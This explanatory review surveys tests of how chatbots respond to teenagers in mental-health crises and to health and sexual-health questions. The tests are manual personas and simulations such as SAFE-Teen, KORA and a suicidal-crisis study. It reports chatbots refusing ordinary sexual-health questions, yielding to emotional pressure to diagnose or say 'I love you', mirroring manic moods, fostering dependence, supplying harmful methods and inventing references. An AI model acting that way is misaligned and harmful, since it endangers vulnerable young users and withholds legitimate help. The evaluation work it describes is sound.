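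Chatbots may handle suicide better because companies have concentrated their safety work on it. An explicit statement about suicide is also easier to recognise than signs that are alarming only in combination. Feeling elated before an exam, for example, is normal, but it becomes worrying when the person has also gone two nights without sleep. Sycophancy probably makes the problem worse, since a person in a manic or psychotic state may sound delighted, and a chatbot that matches the user's mood will respond with the same enthusiasm.

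Common Sense Media also suggests that chatbots process each message somewhat independently. This is technically misleading, because a language model normally receives the earlier messages again before each reply. More likely, the model gives too little weight to the warning signs in those messages.

When a tester told ChatGPT outright that she was injuring herself, it directed her to a crisis line and a trusted adult. In a longer chat, a tester used a milder word for the injury and asked how to hide the scars at swimming practice, and ChatGPT recommended products. The conversations differed in length, wording and what the tester asked for, so comparing them can't show which difference changed the response. Peart and colleagues' controlled experiment suggests that spreading out the warning signs alone is enough to weaken a chatbot's response.

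The bots' responses also seem to depend on wording. All the bots Clark tested responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide, but three supported the girl's wish for "eternity", which Clark doubts they understood. Time's *A Psychiatrist Posed As a Teen With Therapy Chatbots* reports that Replika ended the conversation and urged him to seek help when he mentioned suicide directly, but responded with joy to a euphemism.

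All four chatbots did poorly, but Claude did best and Meta AI did worst. When a tester mentioned an impulsive tattoo, trouble concentrating and a sudden urge to leave school, Claude linked the three and kept urging her to speak to a counsellor or parent. Meta AI told a tester with a similar plan that a break could be good for her and asked where she would go first. But Claude spent much of one conversation treating signs of bulimia as a digestive problem.

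None of the four tests reports a comparison with healthy teenagers, so they don't show how often chatbots raise false alarms. A chatbot could do well in all four by sending every user to a counsellor, but a 16-year-old who was just tired of school might find that intrusive and stop confiding in anyone.

### How the companies responded

Replika and Nomi told Time that their products are only for adults and that anyone posing as a minor breaks their terms. This defence is weak because both bots asked Clark to confirm that he was 18, then continued the conversation when he gave a much younger age. OpenAI said that ChatGPT is not a substitute for professional care and often encourages users to seek it. Character.AI did not immediately respond, but it announced a ban on minors in October 2025, according to Klein (2025) in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*. Brewster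 and colleagues report no responses from companies.

O'Brien and Ortutay report that OpenAI did not directly address the *Fake Friend* findings but said it was working on better detection of distress. In September 2025 the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, posing as a 13-year-old in Dublin, used OpenAI's reporting form to flag 20 harmful replies from GPT-5. The group received one answer in two weeks, which did not address the content, according to its report *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

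Meta objected that Common Sense Media had tested its chatbot before important updates. OpenAI told Klein that the assessment overlooked its crisis hotlines, break reminders and notifications to parents. OpenAI's objection is partly fair, since the testers deliberately left out parental notifications. Google pointed to its protections for minors, and Anthropic said that Claude is not built for minors, according to Creative Collaboration's *Experts* (2025), a repost of a Mashable story.

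The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the share of ChatGPT's replies to prompts about psychosis or mania that followed the company's rules rose from 27% to 92% after an update in October 2025. Common Sense Media tested the updated version and found little change in long conversations, apart from more frequent advice to talk to a trusted adult. Both results could be right if OpenAI's prompts were more explicit than Common Sense Media's, or if a reply could satisfy OpenAI's rules by mentioning an adult without recognising the psychosis.

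### From a test to a real teenager

In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) reviewed these tests alongside studies of chatbots and suicide in the general population. They work at Crisis Text Line, a US counselling service, so they know how people in crisis write but also have a stake in human crisis support. They conclude that chatbots respond least reliably to risk that is indirect, ambiguous or revealed gradually, which they regard as typical of how adolescents communicate. That claim about adolescents is hard to check because they found no study of real conversations between young people and chatbots about suicide.

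General-purpose chatbots gave a less than fully appropriate reply in 17% of Brewster and colleagues' emergencies, in which a teenager disclosed a problem. ChatGPT gave harmful replies to 53% of the *Fake Friend* prompts, most of which asked for something dangerous. Because the prompts differed in this way, both figures could be accurate. Results also varied by subject within *Fake Friend*. Zuromski and colleagues give a rate of 44% for the self-harm persona, which implies about 58% for the other two together. Companion chatbots did worse than general-purpose ones in both studies that compared them.

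These tests are good evidence that the failures can happen, and in some situations they happened too often to dismiss as flukes. How often real teenagers encounter them also depends on how common such situations are. Suppose a chatbot fails in half of conversations like the testers'. If one in 1,000 teenage conversations is like that, one in 2,000 will go wrong in this way, but if only one in 100,000 is, one in 200,000 will. The tests can't show how common these conversations are, because the researchers chose the situations.

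The tests also do not show what happens afterwards. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that followed young users over time to see whether chatbots changed their risk of suicide or their use of treatment. Clark told Time that most children would be fine after talking to even the strangest of the bots he tested, but he worries about the vulnerable minority. Lawsuits over several deaths concern such vulnerable users. A reply that passes a test may also not help much. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study of adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, in which none reported using a crisis line even though chatbots had referred them to one.

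Testing by hand also limits how many situations researchers can try and how often they can repeat the tests when a new model appears. Automated simulations such as SAFE-Teen, in which a second AI model plays the teenager, can cover far more situations.

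## Automated simulations of conversations with teenagers

In an automated simulation, one language model plays the teenager and another, the judge, grades the chatbot's replies against written criteria. The validity of the results depends on whether the simulated teenager behaves like a real one and whether the judge grades as a clinician would.

In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and teenagers aged 13 to 17. The researchers work at Stanford University and Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models.

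### How SAFE-Teen works

Twelve US clinicians who had treated adolescents helped design the test. They wrote 106 scenarios, some based on real cases with identifying details removed, and a second clinician checked that each sounded realistic. Each scenario gives the teenager's age, circumstances and sources of support, an opening message, and facts that can come out later. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, played the teenager, answering each chatbot message with short, casual replies for up to 20 exchanges.

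SAFE-Teen also compares different reactions by the teenager to the same chatbot reply. When a chatbot suggested telling a parent, the software copied the conversation, and the teenager agreed in one copy and declined in the other. When a chatbot refused a request, the teenager accepted the refusal, asked again in a different way, or applied emotional pressure. When a chatbot asked about something the teenager had not mentioned, the teenager answered directly, partially or evasively, or gave a denial. These branches turned the 106 scenarios into 983 variants. The copies are identical up to the branching point, so any consistent difference afterwards probably comes from the teenager's reaction.

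The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, applied 22 criteria one at a time. It first decided whether a criterion was relevant to the conversation, then rated the chatbot as passing, partly passing or failing. Fourteen criteria concern acute harm, such as suicide risk, abuse and eating disorders. Six concern medical and therapeutic limits, such as not diagnosing the user, and two concern emotional dependence and romantic or sexual talk.

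Mock and colleagues ran the scenarios on every chatbot both without a system prompt and with a "teen-aware" one based on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18. This prompt gave the user's age as 13 to 17. It instructed the chatbot to encourage support from trusted people, avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence, refuse harmful requests, and direct a teenager in immediate danger to emergency help.

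### What the headline failure rate means

Across all 18 chatbots, 43.3% of applicable ratings were failures when there was no system prompt, and the teen-aware prompt cut this to 24.9%. Each chatbot gets one rating per criterion and scenario, taken from the branch in which it did worst, so these percentages are not shares of conversations.

Suppose a 15-year-old asks whether she has depression, and the chatbot declines to diagnose her. She accepts this in one branch, rephrases the question in a second and presses harder in a third. The chatbot gives a diagnosis only in the third branch, but it still fails the scenario. If it passes all three branches of another scenario, it has failed one of six branches (17%) but one of two scenarios (50%).

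The rates for individual branches are much lower. Without the teen-aware prompt, chatbots failed 19.9% of the time when the teenager accepted outside help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it. With the prompt, the rates were 12.7% and 12.9%. These rates cover only conversations in which the chatbot offered help. Those conversations may have been going better than the rest, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap.

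The headline rate is still useful because the rule identifies chatbots that are safe only with teenagers who accept the first answer, which isn't safe enough. But a test with more branches per scenario would produce a higher rate from the same chatbot.

### What the teen-aware prompt changed

The prompt reduced failures for every chatbot, but by very different amounts for different dangers. For the first two areas, the rates without the prompt come from adding up the counts that Mock and colleagues give for each chatbot.

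| Area or criterion | Failure rate without the prompt | Failure rate with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Acute harm (14 criteria)** | 37.1% | 24.5% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Not helping with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| **Medical and therapeutic limits (6 criteria)** | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| **Relationship with the chatbot (2 criteria)** | 51.8% | 14.3% |
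| Not encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Not forming a romantic or sexual relationship | 26% | 5% |

Chatbots improved most on behaviour that the prompt explicitly forbids. The prompt tells the chatbot what to do about immediate danger but, as Mock and colleagues describe it, does not tell it to look for indirect signs of suicide risk. Chatbots still failed about three quarters of the time when a teenager had recently self-harmed. To pass, a chatbot had to check for both suicidal intent and injury, so a kind reply with a crisis line could still fail.

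The contrast between emotional dependence and suicide risk is partly due to the rating scale. On emotional dependence, partial passes rose from 42% to 67% with the prompt, but full passes were still only about 18%. Indirect suicide risk has no partial rating, so a reply that improved without meeting the whole standard would still count as a failure.

Without the prompt, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With it, they ranged from 7.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Muse Spark's 7.5% came on a setting that lets it reason at length before replying. On its minimal setting, it failed about 14.5% of the time with the prompt. Teenagers on free accounts may not get the slower, more expensive setting.

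### When the teenager pushes back

Without the teen-aware prompt, emotional pressure after a refusal raised failures by 11.9 percentage points on substance misuse, 11.8 on mental health diagnosis and 9.7 on medication advice. Failures on these limits rose for more than 80% of the chatbots. The prompt cut the increase to 4.0 points on substance misuse, but only to 9.9 on mental health diagnosis. These figures cover only conversations in which the chatbot had set a limit, so they show how often an initially cautious chatbot gives in.

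In one conversation, a simulated 16-year-old had nightmares about an aunt who used to hit them and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether this was post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The chatbot said it could not diagnose anyone and described the usual symptoms. The teenager kept asking and complained that it was sending them away. After the sixth request, the chatbot replied that PTSD was likely, though it had received little new information since the first. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Luna said "I love you" after a simulated 14-year-old repeatedly asked it to. Neither chatbot had the teen-aware prompt.

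When simulated teenagers declined outside help, failures rose most for emotional dependence, by 17.6 points without the prompt but only 1.6 points with it. This is encouraging, because teenagers who refuse to talk to anyone else are most at risk of relying on a chatbot.

### Noticing a risk without acting on it

Many chatbots write out reasoning before they reply, and nine of the 18 save this text in full. Mock and colleagues had an AI model check whether the reasoning identified the risk and planned the steps that the criterion requires. The failure rate was 66% for replies whose reasoning did not identify the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but did not plan every step, and 14% when it did both.

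The low figure is partly expected, because a chatbot that plans the required steps will usually carry them out. The small gap between 66% and 58% is more informative. Chatbots probably notice risks more often in easy cases, which would widen the gap, so noticing a risk may help even less than these figures suggest. Saved reasoning can also omit things that influenced the reply.

In 6% of cases, the chatbot identified the risk in its reasoning but chose to skip or delay a required step, almost always because the teenager had refused help. Grok 4.7, for example, recognised that a teenager was still thinking about self-harm but decided not to ask about it. At the start of a conversation, chatbots mentioned 30% of the details that clinicians had marked as important in their reasoning without connecting them to any danger, and overlooked only 1% entirely. Better detection alone would therefore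 probably not fix most of these failures.

### How far to trust the judge

Ten clinicians reviewed 30 of the simulated conversations, with three rating each one. At least two of the three gave the same answer for 612 pairs of a conversation and a criterion, and the judge matched that answer in 91% of them. Much of this agreement was easy to reach, because in most pairs the criterion obviously did not apply, as with a criterion about violence and a conversation about medication.

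The harder task is grading a reply when the criterion does apply. Only 58 pairs tested this, fewer than three per criterion on average. Agreement on them was 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers often treat 0.8 as good and about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The judge is therefore accurate enough to detect large differences, such as the fall in emotional dependence, but small differences between chatbots are unreliable.

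The clinicians also disagreed with one another (alpha = 0.55 across all their ratings), particularly about when a chatbot should ask about further dangers and when asking would give the teenager new worries. A better judge can't settle these disagreements, because there is no single clinical opinion for it to match.

### Other simulations and the ranking of products

KORA is a public benchmark of how AI models treat children aged 7 to 17. Its test conversations last about three exchanges and cover risks from grooming to cheating at school. KORA's co-developer Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that models failed in nearly half of the scenarios on average. In a second test, described in KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, a simulated child used 11 consumer apps through their ordinary interfaces.

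Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested how chatbots respond as a suicidal crisis deepens. They work at Singapore's media regulator and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They simulated six users, including a 13-year-old girl and a 17-year-old boy, each at two stages: having suicidal thoughts and making a plan.

| Test | Simulated users | What it tested | What it varied |
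|---|---|---|---|
| Mock and colleagues | Ages 13–17 | 18 chatbots through developer interfaces | The teenager's reactions, and the system prompt |
| KORA, models | Ages 7–17 | 32 models through developer interfaces | The risk, the child's age and motives, and whether the model knew the age |
| KORA, apps | Ages 10–17 | 11 consumer apps | The risk and the child's age |
| Liao, Lim and colleagues | Six people aged 13–68 | Character.AI, Replika and four general-purpose chatbots, as the public uses them | The stage of the crisis, the user and the companion character |

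In the crisis test, five or more harmful behaviours occurred in 85 to 93% of conversations with three Character.AI characters and in 77% of those with Replika, both companion products. Among general-purpose chatbots, the rate was 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. This fits Brewster and colleagues' finding, from manual tests, that companions handle emergencies worse than general-purpose chatbots. However, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.3, which is also a general-purpose chatbot, so a parent can't infer safety from the type of product alone.

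These percentages pool all six users, four of whom were adults. At the planning stage, companion chatbots averaged 16.0 harmful behaviours per conversation with the 13-year-old girl and 18.3 with the 17-year-old boy. The general-purpose chatbots, including Grok, averaged 6.2 with the girl and 5.1 with the boy. Character.AI had already announced a ban on minors, so the girl represents a child who got past it.

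The counts give equal weight to harmful behaviours that differ greatly in severity. Most of GPT-5.5's harmful behaviours involved displacing human connection, whereas companion chatbots sometimes supplied harmful methods once a user had a plan. Companion chatbots also directed users with suicidal thoughts to crisis help in only 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for general-purpose chatbots. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations, so its failures, like many in SAFE-Teen, came mainly from how it responded afterwards. Six experts endorsed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but Liao, Lim and colleagues do not report comparing the judge's labels with human ratings of the conversations.

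KORA's test of 11 apps also included education apps, which were safer than both companions and general assistants. Across all the apps, 47% of the 1,144 conversations received a failing grade. Seven apps coached a child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. With 104 conversations per app, each app's failure rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, so apps with similar rates can't be reliably ranked.

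Two other studies cover only AI companions. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, ran nine high-risk personas through Replika and found that it often mirrored or normalised talk of self-harm and disordered eating. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, studied 102 real adults using role-play companions over 14 days and compared those with different levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Risky exchanges began at less predictable times among the more vulnerable participants, which a simulation with scripted events could easily miss.

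Among general-purpose chatbots, Google's models did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's in SAFE-Teen, in KORA's model benchmark and in the crisis test. Anthropic's Claude models did best in KORA and the crisis test, but in SAFE-Teen they failed 31% of the time without the teen-aware prompt, compared with 14 to 24% for OpenAI's. The difference came mainly from failures to keep to medical and therapeutic limits, so the ranking depends on how much weight one gives to a chatbot's willingness to diagnose. The tests also used different versions of the models.

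Herlin found, as Mock and colleagues did, that every model improved when it was told it was talking to a child. KORA's prompt added only the child's age, which suggests that models can adjust without detailed instructions. Herlin reports an average gain of 26 points, which is hard to reconcile with her figures for separate areas, which range from 8 to 27. The gain for psychological and emotional safety was only 14 points.

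### What simulated teenagers leave out

No real adolescent took part in SAFE-Teen or checked the simulated messages. When clinicians compared two candidate models for the role of the teenager, they rated GPT-5.6 Terra "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. These ratings suggest that the individual conversations were realistic, but clinicians mostly know how teenagers talk to clinicians, which may differ from how they talk to chatbots. A simulated teenager may also keep pressing for 20 exchanges when a real one would give up, change the subject or try another app.

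*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play companion characters while simulated users, not all of them young, tried to draw out a particular harm. The share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one exchange to 28.1% with seven. Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to fail, so this rise doesn't show that safeguards weakened. If every reply had carried an independent 9.8% risk, about 51% of the seven-exchange conversations would have been unsafe.

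Dependence may take weeks to develop. A simulated teenager can claim to have talked to a chatbot every night for ten months, but the chatbot has no record of those conversations. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulated relationships lasting 30 days and tracked the share whose average safety score was still at least as high as on the first day. Averaged over the month, this share was 51.3% for users aged 14 to 18 and 54.5 to 56.1% for other age groups. The paper concludes that short tests overestimate safety most for adolescents. But if the scores had only fluctuated around a constant level, about half of the averages would have fallen below the first day's score anyway, so the result is weak evidence of decline. The differences between age groups are also small.

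SAFE-Teen also reached its chatbots through developer interfaces. In *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, Torney warns that such tests can leave out a product's own system prompt, crisis features, memory and parental controls, and so score a version that no teenager has used. ChatGPT's teen version, for instance, might do better than the same model did in SAFE-Teen. But consumer apps are not always safer. KORA tested apps and models with the same simulated child and judge, and the apps failed about as often as the models, although the two tests covered different products and age ranges.

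Some of SAFE-Teen's criteria are also open to dispute. The chatbot that eventually told the 16-year-old, under pressure, that PTSD was likely broke the rule against diagnosis. Yet hearing that a recognised condition might explain the nightmares could make a teenager more willing to see a therapist. A simulation without real teenagers cannot show whether this happens more often than a wrong diagnosis does harm.

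## Checks on the accuracy of health and sexual health information

Many health questions are not emergencies. A 15-year-old may ask a chatbot whether the pill causes infertility or which foods build muscle, and the danger is a wrong or incomplete answer. To check for such answers, researchers ask one or more chatbots a fixed set of questions, and experts grade the responses against medical guidelines.

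### How experts grade an answer

Researchers may take the questions from medical organisations' lists of common queries, search-engine data or real users. Ideally, graders do not know which chatbot wrote an answer, and they work separately so that researchers can measure how often they agree. In *A Comparative Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Platforms*, a gynaecologist and a nurse graded answers about birth control without being told which chatbot wrote them, but they worked together, which can hide disagreement.

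Most tests score correctness, and many add other criteria. Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, developed an unusually full set of criteria for judging answers in Nepali.

| Criterion | How an answer can fail |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | One or more parts are wrong (partly accurate), or most of the information is (inaccurate) |
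| Relevance | The user asks about period pain, and the answer explains how to manage bleeding |
| Adequacy | The answer leaves out something critical |
| Cultural fit | It recommends a contraceptive that nobody sells in Nepal |
| Currency | It relies on a law that has since changed |
| Length | It is too long to be useful |
| Safety | It advises someone facing violence to stay silent |

Other tests check the references that chatbots give. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that ChatGPT-5.2 invented between 18% and 50% of its references when answering questions about rosacea, a skin condition. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which avoids invented references but gives readers no sources to check.

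Reading level is usually calculated with a formula. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school year a reader needs to have reached, is 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59. An answer with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 8.0, which suits a reader of about 13 or 14. One with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores 12.3, around the end of secondary school. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so the word "chlamydia" raises the score even if the chatbot explains it. A teenager can ask for a simpler version, but only if they realise they have misunderstood.

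Health advice can be dangerous because of what it omits, even when every sentence is accurate. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in eClinicalMedicine, describes a test in which chatbots left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage and suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history. Users are unlikely to notice such gaps, and a confident tone makes them even less likely to check.

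### Half the answers problematic

In February 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the 250 answers. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. Of the answers, 49.6% were problematic and 19.6% highly so, according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a summary by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The study appeared in the journal BMJ Open in 2026.

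The researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, so the rate of problematic answers to ordinary questions is probably lower. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the publisher's press release, acknowledges that this approach may have overstated the problem. The study did not examine young users. The rosacea paper cites a test of four chatbots on patients' requests for medical advice, in which problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and unsafe ones from 5 to 13%. These rates are lower but still concerning, although the two tests may have defined "problematic" differently.

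Most of the highly problematic answers (40 of 49) came from open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, rather than closed prompts, which often had a single correct answer. A boy who asks which supplements build muscle fastest assumes that some of them work well, and a reply that just lists supplements leaves that assumption unchallenged.

The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, followed by athletic performance. The last two are a concern for teenagers who want to change their bodies. BMJ Group reports that the answers were consistently confident, with few caveats, and that no chatbot produced a fully accurate list of references. Readers therefore had few clues about which answers to doubt. The answers were written at a reading level suited to college graduates.

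Newer models may do better. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, which tested answers about a wrist injury, found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers and no potentially harmful advice. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave four of these answers each. ChatGPT 5.5 made no such errors in 11 answers and wrote at about a grade 8 reading level. But with only 11 answers, its true error rate could still be as high as about 24%, and wrist injuries probably attract less misinformation than diets.

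### Sex, contraception and pregnancy

Sharma and colleagues ran the largest of the sexual health tests, with questions from real users. They recruited 9,035 people in Nepal, of whom 30% were aged 11 to 20 and 36% were aged 21 to 30. Between October 2023 and February 2024, participants used two chatbots based on GPT-3.5, one of which could also look up passages in 22 health documents. Experts found 62.1% of the answers accurate and 13.8% inaccurate, but only 35.1% met every criterion.

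The gap between 62.1% and 35.1% shows how much a test can miss if it scores accuracy alone. However, part of the gap arises because the researchers capped the length of the chatbots' answers, and 65% of them stopped mid-sentence. Many of these would count as inadequate regardless of the model's knowledge. The experts marked 98 answers, less than 1%, as unsafe.

Sharma and colleagues also put 100 of the questions to GPT-4. Its accuracy was 50%, compared with 26% for GPT-3.5 on the same questions, and 12 of its answers met every criterion, compared with 1. GPT-3.5's accuracy across all questions was 62.1%, so these 100 must have been unusually hard or the grading unusually strict. Of GPT-4's 21 inaccurate answers, 17 were in Nepali written in Latin letters, the script that most participants used. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, but good results in English are still weak evidence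 of how well they perform in a language with far less training text.

The setting probably affected what people asked, because they used the chatbot in group workshops where others might see their screens. Menstruation and sex were the most common topics, while consent accounted for 0.26% of conversations and sexual violence for almost none. A teenager using the chatbot alone might ask about consent and sexual violence more often.

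Chatbots did better in English on the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* (Laily, 2026) reports eight conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and the health chatbot Docus, in which researchers posed as 22-year-old men and women. They asked 21 to 24 questions in each conversation, some adapted from a scale that measures belief in vaccine conspiracies. The researchers found no fabricated information or wrong figures, and every chatbot was neutral or favourable towards vaccination. However, the answers had average reading grades from 10.7 for ChatGPT to 13.2 for Claude, against a target of grade 8 or below, and some links were broken or irrelevant.

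These conversations took place in the same month as the BMJ Open test and also included loaded questions, but the results were far better. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since chatbots also did best on vaccines in the BMJ Open test. Health agencies have published detailed rebuttals of vaccine myths for years, so models have had plenty of correct text to learn from. Advice on supplements and diets is more contested, and much of it comes from people with products to sell.

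The best result was for contraception. In January 2026, Psilopatis, Emons and Zwimpfer gave ten invented cases to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini and to OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot (*The Role of Large Language Models in Hormonal Contraception Consultation*, 2026). All three included every essential safety point in all ten cases. With so few cases, the true rate at which each chatbot would do this could still be as low as about 72%.

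The wording of the cases is a bigger limitation. Each began like a medical note and included the relevant danger sign. One patient, aged 22, wanted contraception and had headaches with disturbed speech and weakness, which are signs of migraine with aura. Contraceptives containing oestrogen are unsafe for people with this condition. A 17-year-old who asks a chatbot which pill is best for acne may never mention her headaches. The chatbot would then have to ask about them, and Psilopatis and colleagues sent no follow-up messages that could have tested whether it would.

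The evidence on abortion is thinner. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT misrepresented the safety of self-managed abortion with medication. It also cites an experiment with TikTok videos about home remedies for abortion, in which participants were sometimes less likely to call the content misinformation when they knew that ChatGPT had produced it. *The OB-GYN Take on GPT*, published in January 2026, includes the question "Is abortion safe?", but the researchers asked it in April 2023, so the answers come from models that companies have since replaced.

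Researchers who asked Snapchat's My AI about consent, including sexual assault, sexting and refusing sex, received generally consistent answers with some variation, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Research on LGBTQ+ health has paid even less attention to young people. In one test, researchers asked questions from a gay man's point of view about sex after prostate cancer treatment, a concern of much older men.

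### When a chatbot refuses to answer

If a test grades only the answers a chatbot gives, a chatbot that declines hard questions will seem more accurate than it is. Refusals hardly affected the results of the BMJ Open test, because there were only two, both from Meta AI, on questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments.

Refusals were more common in a comparison of free chatbots on 20 sexual health questions. *Study Looks into Which Free AI Chatbots Can Be Trusted*, a summary from the Sexual Medicine Society of North America (SMSNA), reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI and Perplexity answered all 20, while Copilot skipped two, Gemini three and the Indian chatbot Krutrim 14. Some of the unanswered questions were about orgasms. SMSNA suggests that companies have added content blocks because of concern about AI sexual partners. If so, measures against sexual role-play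 are also blocking ordinary health information.

Meta AI received the highest ratings overall and Krutrim the lowest. But the raters tended to trust answers they found clear and readable, so the ranking partly reflects presentation, and a wrong answer could score well if it was fluent.

Teenagers may be refused answers more often than adults because products for minors, such as ChatGPT's teen version, restrict sexual content. If a filter cannot tell an erotic story from a question about a split condom, it may block advice that is useful only for a few days. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions from an adult account and a teen account.

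### Food, weight and appearance

Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025), in *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, posed as children using scripts they wrote for ten personas aged 10 to 15. Some were curious about weight or dieting, some were unhappy with their bodies, and two showed signs of an eating disorder. The researchers ran each script once on ChatGPT 3.5 and once on Claude Instant in the winter of 2023–24.

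Much of the advice was sensible. The chatbots warned against extreme diets, and in all 20 conversations they encouraged the child to talk to a trusted adult or a professional. When a child compared their looks with other people's, the chatbots explained that bodies differ and that worth does not depend on appearance. But when asked about weight or diet, they often treated weight control as part of being healthy and suggested ways to eat less. When asked about commercial diets, they listed popular ones, sometimes after the child had given their age. They never referred a child to a regulated service such as the NHS, even when they appeared to recognise distress or plans for disordered eating.

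All of this advice could be accurate, but an underweight 15-year-old who wants to lose weight in secret could take it as permission. The chatbots did not ask for details that might have revealed such a danger. Sheen and colleagues propose that a chatbot ask more questions and, once a child mentions secrecy, stop giving diet and exercise advice and direct the child to support. They do not recommend refusing every question about weight loss, because teenagers might then turn to eating disorder forums.

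Both models are now obsolete, and the study ran each script only once, which is too few runs to measure how often each kind of reply occurs. But newer chatbots also handled signs of eating disorders poorly in Common Sense Media's 2025 tests.

The risk in a full diet plan is harder to see, because every meal can look healthy while the total nutrients are too low for someone who is still growing. A teenager would have to add up the nutrients to find out. *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* reports this kind of shortfall. The paper also cites a comparison of weight-loss plans from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, which were of generally acceptable quality but missed their energy targets. In a review of ChatGPT research that it cites, most studies found satisfactory accuracy, and some found results as good as a dietitian's or better.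 The same review warned about safety and nutrient adequacy, so good average performance does not rule out a plan that is wrong for a particular child.

### How many young people ask about sex

Thorn's *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026) reports that 18% of people aged 9 to 17 in a 2025 survey had used a chatbot to find information about sexual health. Vilcarino's *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (2026) gives 26% for puberty or sexual health from the same survey. The two figures nearly match if the 26% is a share of chatbot users, who made up 67% of the sample, since 26% of 67% is about 17%. The same conversion turns Vilcarino's 31% for romantic advice into Thorn's 21%.

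A survey by the children's charity Plan International UK found that one in ten people in the UK aged 16 to 25, about 700,000, had relied on chatbots for information about sexual health. EdCentral, an education website, reports the result in an undated summary that seems to come from 2023, when chatbots were much less common. The Independent's *Experts issue Christmas STI warning and urge caution over asking AI* gives a figure of 38%, but for everyone in the UK over 16. South West Londoner's *The shocking reality of Gen Z period shame* reports that one in three members of Generation Z seek advice about periods from chatbots, online forums and social media instead of seeing their doctor. That figure combines three sources, so the share who use chatbots could be much smaller.

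Only one of these surveys asked whether the chatbot was right. In January 2026, a commercial website about medical tests polled 2,520 Americans aged 18 to 29. A fifth had asked a chatbot about sexually transmitted infections (STIs), and about half of those had sought a diagnosis. Of those who later got tested, 31% reported a result that contradicted the chatbot. The website has an interest in persuading people to get tested, and the figure depends on respondents' memory of what the chatbot wrote. They could easily remember being told they had an infection when the chatbot had only said it was possible.

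Among people who said the chatbot had indicated an infection, 53% tested negative. Among those who said it had indicated none, 15% tested positive. Most of the errors were therefore probably false alarms, which cause worry but also give people a reason to get tested. False reassurance is more dangerous because an untreated infection can do damage and spread to partners. The 15% seems to represent only about ten people, and it excludes anyone who trusted the reassurance and never got tested. About a quarter of those who sought a diagnosis did not get tested, and the poll did not measure how many of them were infected.

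### Outcomes and the alternatives

No study appears to have measured whether chatbot advice changes young people's rates of infection, unintended pregnancy or delayed care. The January poll comes closest, but it has no comparison group. There is also no good evidence that the advice improves their health.

Whether a chatbot does more good than harm also depends on what a young person would have done without it. Its answer may be worse than a school nurse's but better than none. Many teenagers have few people to ask. Digital Wellness Lab's *What We Learned About How Teens Navigate Sex, Relationships, and Social Media* reports that, of 1,124 Americans aged 16 to 18 surveyed in early 2026, 39% had never talked about sexual health or protection with a parent or guardian, and 43% had never done so with a healthcare provider. About a quarter had received no formal sex education, and more than half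 of those had learnt nothing about the subject from their parents either. Boys had missed out more than girls in every setting.

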